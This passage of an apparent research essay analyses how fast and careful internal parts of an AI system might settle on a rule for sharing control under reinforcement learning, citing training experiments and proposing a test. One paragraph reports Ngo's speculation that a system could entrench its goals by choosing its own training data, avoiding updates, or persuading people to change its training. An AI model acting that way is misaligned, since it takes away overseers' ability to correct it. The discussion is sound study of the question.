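- **Careful rule:** the careful part always decides.
- **Repeat rule:** whoever decided last decides again.

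A completed task earns 1, whichever part does it. Each handover from one part to the other subtracts 0.1, because the new part has to reread the work. The repeat rule never requires a handover, so it earns 10 per session. The careful rule requires one handover in half the sessions, so it earns 9.95 on average.

If the parts follow different rules, sessions that begin with the careful part still go smoothly, because both rules leave it in charge. In sessions that begin with the fast part, either both parts try to do the second task or neither does. If the rest of such a session earns nothing, the two kinds of session average (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

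| | Careful part follows the careful rule | Careful part follows the repeat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fast part follows the careful rule | 9.95 | 5.5 |
| Fast part follows the repeat rule | 5.5 | 10 |

This is a coordination game with two strict equilibria, and the repeat rule is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

### Would a shared reward lead to one rule?

Training updates both parts with a single reward, which is one reason to expect the same rule in every run. Neither part can gain at the other's expense, and the game is a potential game whose potential is the reward. If the parts revised their rules one at a time by logit choice with noise level η, they would spend e^(0.05/η) times as long at the repeat rule as at the careful rule, or about 150 times as long when η is 0.01.

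But gradient training on a shared reward can still end at either rule. Let *x* be the probability that the fast part follows the repeat rule, and *y* the probability that the careful part does. The reward increases with *x* at the rate 8.95*y* − 4.45, which is positive only if *y* is above about 0.497, and likewise with *x* and *y* exchanged. So if both start at 0.45, following the gradient leads to the careful rule, even though the repeat rule earns more. Noise could eventually reverse this, but the first part to switch would lose 4.45 in reward. With logit choice at a noise level of 0.01, the switch would take on the order of e⁴⁴⁵ revisions.

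The result is different if one internal switch sets the rule for both parts. If the switch selects the repeat rule with probability *z*, the average reward is 9.95 + 0.05*z*. Because the reward rises with *z*, every run that trains for long enough ends at the repeat rule, wherever it starts. Whether the outcome is predictable therefore depends on whether the parts can change together, as in Newton's model of joint moves, and not just on whether they share a reward.

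Some internal disagreement is useful, which weakens another argument for a single arrangement, that training should remove internal conflict because it wastes effort. That argument does hold for the mismatches in the table. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, with ordinary instruction-following models on 8,262 problems. Conflicts between perspectives were 29 percentage points more common in QwQ-32B's chains of thought than in its ordinary counterpart's output, after adjusting for length. When Kim and colleagues trained small models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, the models questioned themselves and shifted perspective more often.

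These voices in a chain of thought show that training for accuracy can increase internal disagreement, but they aren't evidence of parts with separate aims, because they are all trained on the same reward. If checking helps, the reward favours having one part challenge another, and training should remove only the conflicts that lower reward.

Training may also favour simpler arrangements. The careful rule seems simpler because it doesn't require the system to remember who acted last. Suppose the repeat rule's local learning coefficient is 10 higher. In the free-energy formula for reinforcement learning, the repeat rule's advantage of 0.05 per session outweighs its extra complexity once *n*/log *n* exceeds 10/0.05 = 200, or after roughly 1,460 sessions. A Bayesian learner would therefore start with the careful rule and later switch to the repeat rule. For a language model, however, continuing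 in the style of the preceding text might be simpler than overriding it. We can't use simplicity to predict which rule training will favour until somebody measures the complexity of each.

### Collapse in real training

Reinforcement learning can quickly reduce a mixture of behaviours to one, but not always the best one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models on maths solutions in several formats, including two styles of code and ordinary prose, then rewarded them for correct answers. The models soon wrote nearly all their solutions in a single format.

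In one experiment, a model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in one style of code and 28% in another. It switched almost entirely to the second style, which was more accurate. A model that had seen twice as much of the first style in pretraining began with similar proportions but settled on the first style and ended up less accurate. When the pretraining data included both code styles and prose, a 150-million-parameter model settled on code, while one with a billion parameters settled on prose. When Zhao and colleagues increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model kept some variety in its solutions and was about as accurate.

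These experiments involve formats rather than players, but they show that the outcome can still depend on history when the collapse is rapid. The amount of each format in pretraining affected which one became dominant, even when the models' initial outputs looked similar.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, studied a case closer to the fast and careful parts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each answer with a marker for either a short reply or a long chain of thought. A correct short reply earned a reward of 1, a correct long one slightly less, and a wrong answer −1. They first used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Within 120 updates, the model had almost stopped producing long answers.

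The reward alone doesn't explain this. This form of GRPO averages over all the tokens in an answer, so the marker has a weight of 1/501 when 500 tokens follow it and 1/5,001 when 5,000 do. Updates from short answers therefore dominated the choice. When Fang and colleagues gave the marker the same weight in every answer, the collapse didn't occur. The model learned to use long answers for all the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but for only 13% of those from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

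The reward in this experiment favours a rule that depends on the task. If the deduction for a long correct answer is 0.2 and long answers are right 90% of the time, a long answer has a higher average reward whenever a short one would be right less than 81% of the time. The best single rule therefore doesn't always put the same part in charge, and it still produces different behaviour in different contexts.

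### Arrangements that the reward can't separate

If handing over carries no penalty, the careful rule and the repeat rule both earn 10, so the reward no longer favours either. If answers under both rules succeed equally often, GRPO with a single switch doesn't, on average, push towards either rule. But in any one batch, one rule will probably do slightly better by luck, and training will reinforce it. These random pushes can accumulate, as in a naming game where no label has an advantage.

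Under the method used by Lee and colleagues, different internal weights can earn the same reward. Suppose a third part, which says "yes" 60% of the time, joins the parts that do so 90% and 20% of the time. Under that method, weights of 10%, 10% and 80% on the 90%, 20% and 60% parts give an overall "yes" rate of 60%, and so do weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. A reward that depends only on the answers cannot distinguish these two sets of weights. A preference for simple or nearby solutions might, but the outcome would then depend on how the network represents the parts or where training started.

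*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) gives a more ambitious account of why the effects of history might persist. It treats a system's goals as agents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. The system bargains with these goals because it wants to make them more systematic. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power but don't dominate. Goals that gain influence early can then keep it as others become more capable, much as a person's childhood goals can still influence their adult life. The final mix of goals is therefore highly sensitive to where the system started.

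Ngo calls this picture speculative and vague, and its assumptions don't fit ordinary gradient training well. The training signal comes from outside and changes every part, whether or not the parts have agreed to the change. Ngo also acknowledges that nothing obvious makes bargains between goals binding. In repeated games, the threat of punishment sustains agreements, but a system's earlier self can't punish its later self. Ngo hopes that a system might keep its old commitments so that it can trust its future self to do the same. Wang and Wu's result that learning protects the least satisfied player would apply only if a dissatisfied part could start exploring on its own.

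A model might have more influence over its own development if it helps produce its training data, as it already does in on-policy reinforcement learning. Ngo suggests that a future system could also select or create training data, avoid exploring behaviour that would lead to unwanted updates, or persuade people to change its training.

To entrench itself this way, a less successful part would have to prevent nearly all exploration of the alternative. Suppose a system trains in rounds on its own successful sessions and learns to use each part as often as it appears in them. If the careful part succeeds in 90% of the sessions it handles and the fast part in 80%, each round multiplies the odds of using the careful part by 9/8. If the careful part starts with only 1% of sessions, it reaches half of them after about 39 rounds, but if it starts with none, it never gets any. An early majority could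 persist much more easily if the two parts were equally successful.

### Different runs, contexts and times

A composite agent can have several possible arrangements in three different senses, and evidence about one may tell us little about the others.

| Where arrangements could differ | What to hold fixed | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Between training runs | The training recipe | The random seed |
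| Between contexts | One trained model | The prompt or earlier conversation |
| Over time | One model's line of development | The amount of further training |

With a single switch and a handover cost of 0.1, every run ends at the repeat rule, but behaviour still depends on how each session began. Suppose a user asks on the fifth task for help clearing out old files. The system deletes them immediately if the session opened with the fast part, but asks for confirmation first if it opened with the careful part.

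No utility function over those two outcomes describes both choices, because it would have to rank deleting without asking above asking first and also below it. We could include the history in the description of each outcome, so that "deleting after a fast opening" and "deleting after a careful opening" count as different. A utility function then exists, but we can't use it to predict anything without knowing the history. The system still meets its training objective, since the repeat rule earns the highest possible reward in every session.

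More varied training would reduce this dependence on history. If asking first earned 1 more reward than deleting without asking, a system that had trained on such requests should hand over to the careful part despite the 0.1 penalty for a handover. History would then matter mainly when the parts' rewards differ by less than that penalty, when the reward doesn't measure the difference, or when similar tasks never came up in training.

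Rare mistakes can also weaken the effect of history within a long session. Suppose that before each task, control slips from the fast part to the careful part with probability 2%, and in the other direction with probability 1%. In the long run, the careful part handles two-thirds of the tasks, however the session began. The effect of the opening shrinks by 3% with each task, so 76% of it remains after nine more tasks and only about 5% after 100. The effect of history fades in the same way in a population with mistakes, but here the trained parameters stay fixed, so these slips can't move the model from the repeat rule to the careful rule.

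Further training can change the boundary between contexts by changing the parameters. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models in direct mode only. These models also have a thinking mode that uses the same parameters, and the prompt determines which mode is active. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 17% to 43% on AIME problems, but its answers also became longer and more like those it gave in thinking mode.

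Zhu and colleagues identified the internal activity that distinguishes the two modes. When they replaced this activity in the trained model with the original model's, 75% of the improvement disappeared. They also tripled the parameter changes from training, and about half of the answers then included the marker that ends a block of thinking, although the model hadn't opened one. Training in one mode had apparently drawn on behaviour from the other. Two modes that share parameters may therefore not keep separate conventions, even if they look distinct when training begins.

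### An experiment on internal conventions

Several claims about composite agents rest on argument alone. Wentworth and Ngo offer no experiments showing that goals inside a network bargain, that SGD completes a committee's preferences, or that a model entrenches an internal arrangement through its training data. The experiments on debate, solution formats and thinking modes measure behaviour that could also come from a single agent.

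Researchers could still test whether training leads to one rule for sharing control by using a small model with a short and a long mode, like the one in *Thinkless*. They would train it on sessions of ten tasks that both modes do equally well, choose the first mode at random, and deduct a small penalty from the reward for each switch. To avoid a collapse caused by answer length, they would give the choice of mode the same weight in short and long answers.

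After training, the experimenters would give the model the same fifth task twice, once after a short opening and once after a long one. A model that follows the careful rule would use the long mode both times, and one that follows the repeat rule would use whichever mode it started with. If an outcome occurs in one training run out of ten, thirty runs would have a 96% chance of producing it at least once. The reinforcement learning in *Thinkless* took 600 updates on one machine with four graphics processors, so thirty runs of that size are feasible.

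The experiment should vary the starting point as well as the random seed. Before reinforcement learning, some models could be trained on examples that mostly follow the careful rule, and others on examples that mostly follow the repeat rule. If all of them end at the repeat rule, the reward has overcome the initial preference. If each keeps the rule it started with, the result is path-dependent. Repeating the experiment with no handover cost would show what happens when the reward doesn't favor either rule.

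To test the effect of continued learning, the researchers could add a bonus for the long mode until the models adopt the careful rule, then remove it and keep training. A return to the repeat rule would suggest that the current reward determines the convention. If the models kept the careful rule for as long as the researchers could continue training, the convention would in practice depend on earlier rewards.

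This experiment would show how the modes share control, but not whether each has its own aims. To test this, researchers could train the two modes towards different aims, such as brevity and accuracy, then reward only their joint performance. If the researchers then changed one mode's behaviour, and the other responded by pursuing its original aim at the expense of the joint reward, they would have better reason to model the two modes as players.
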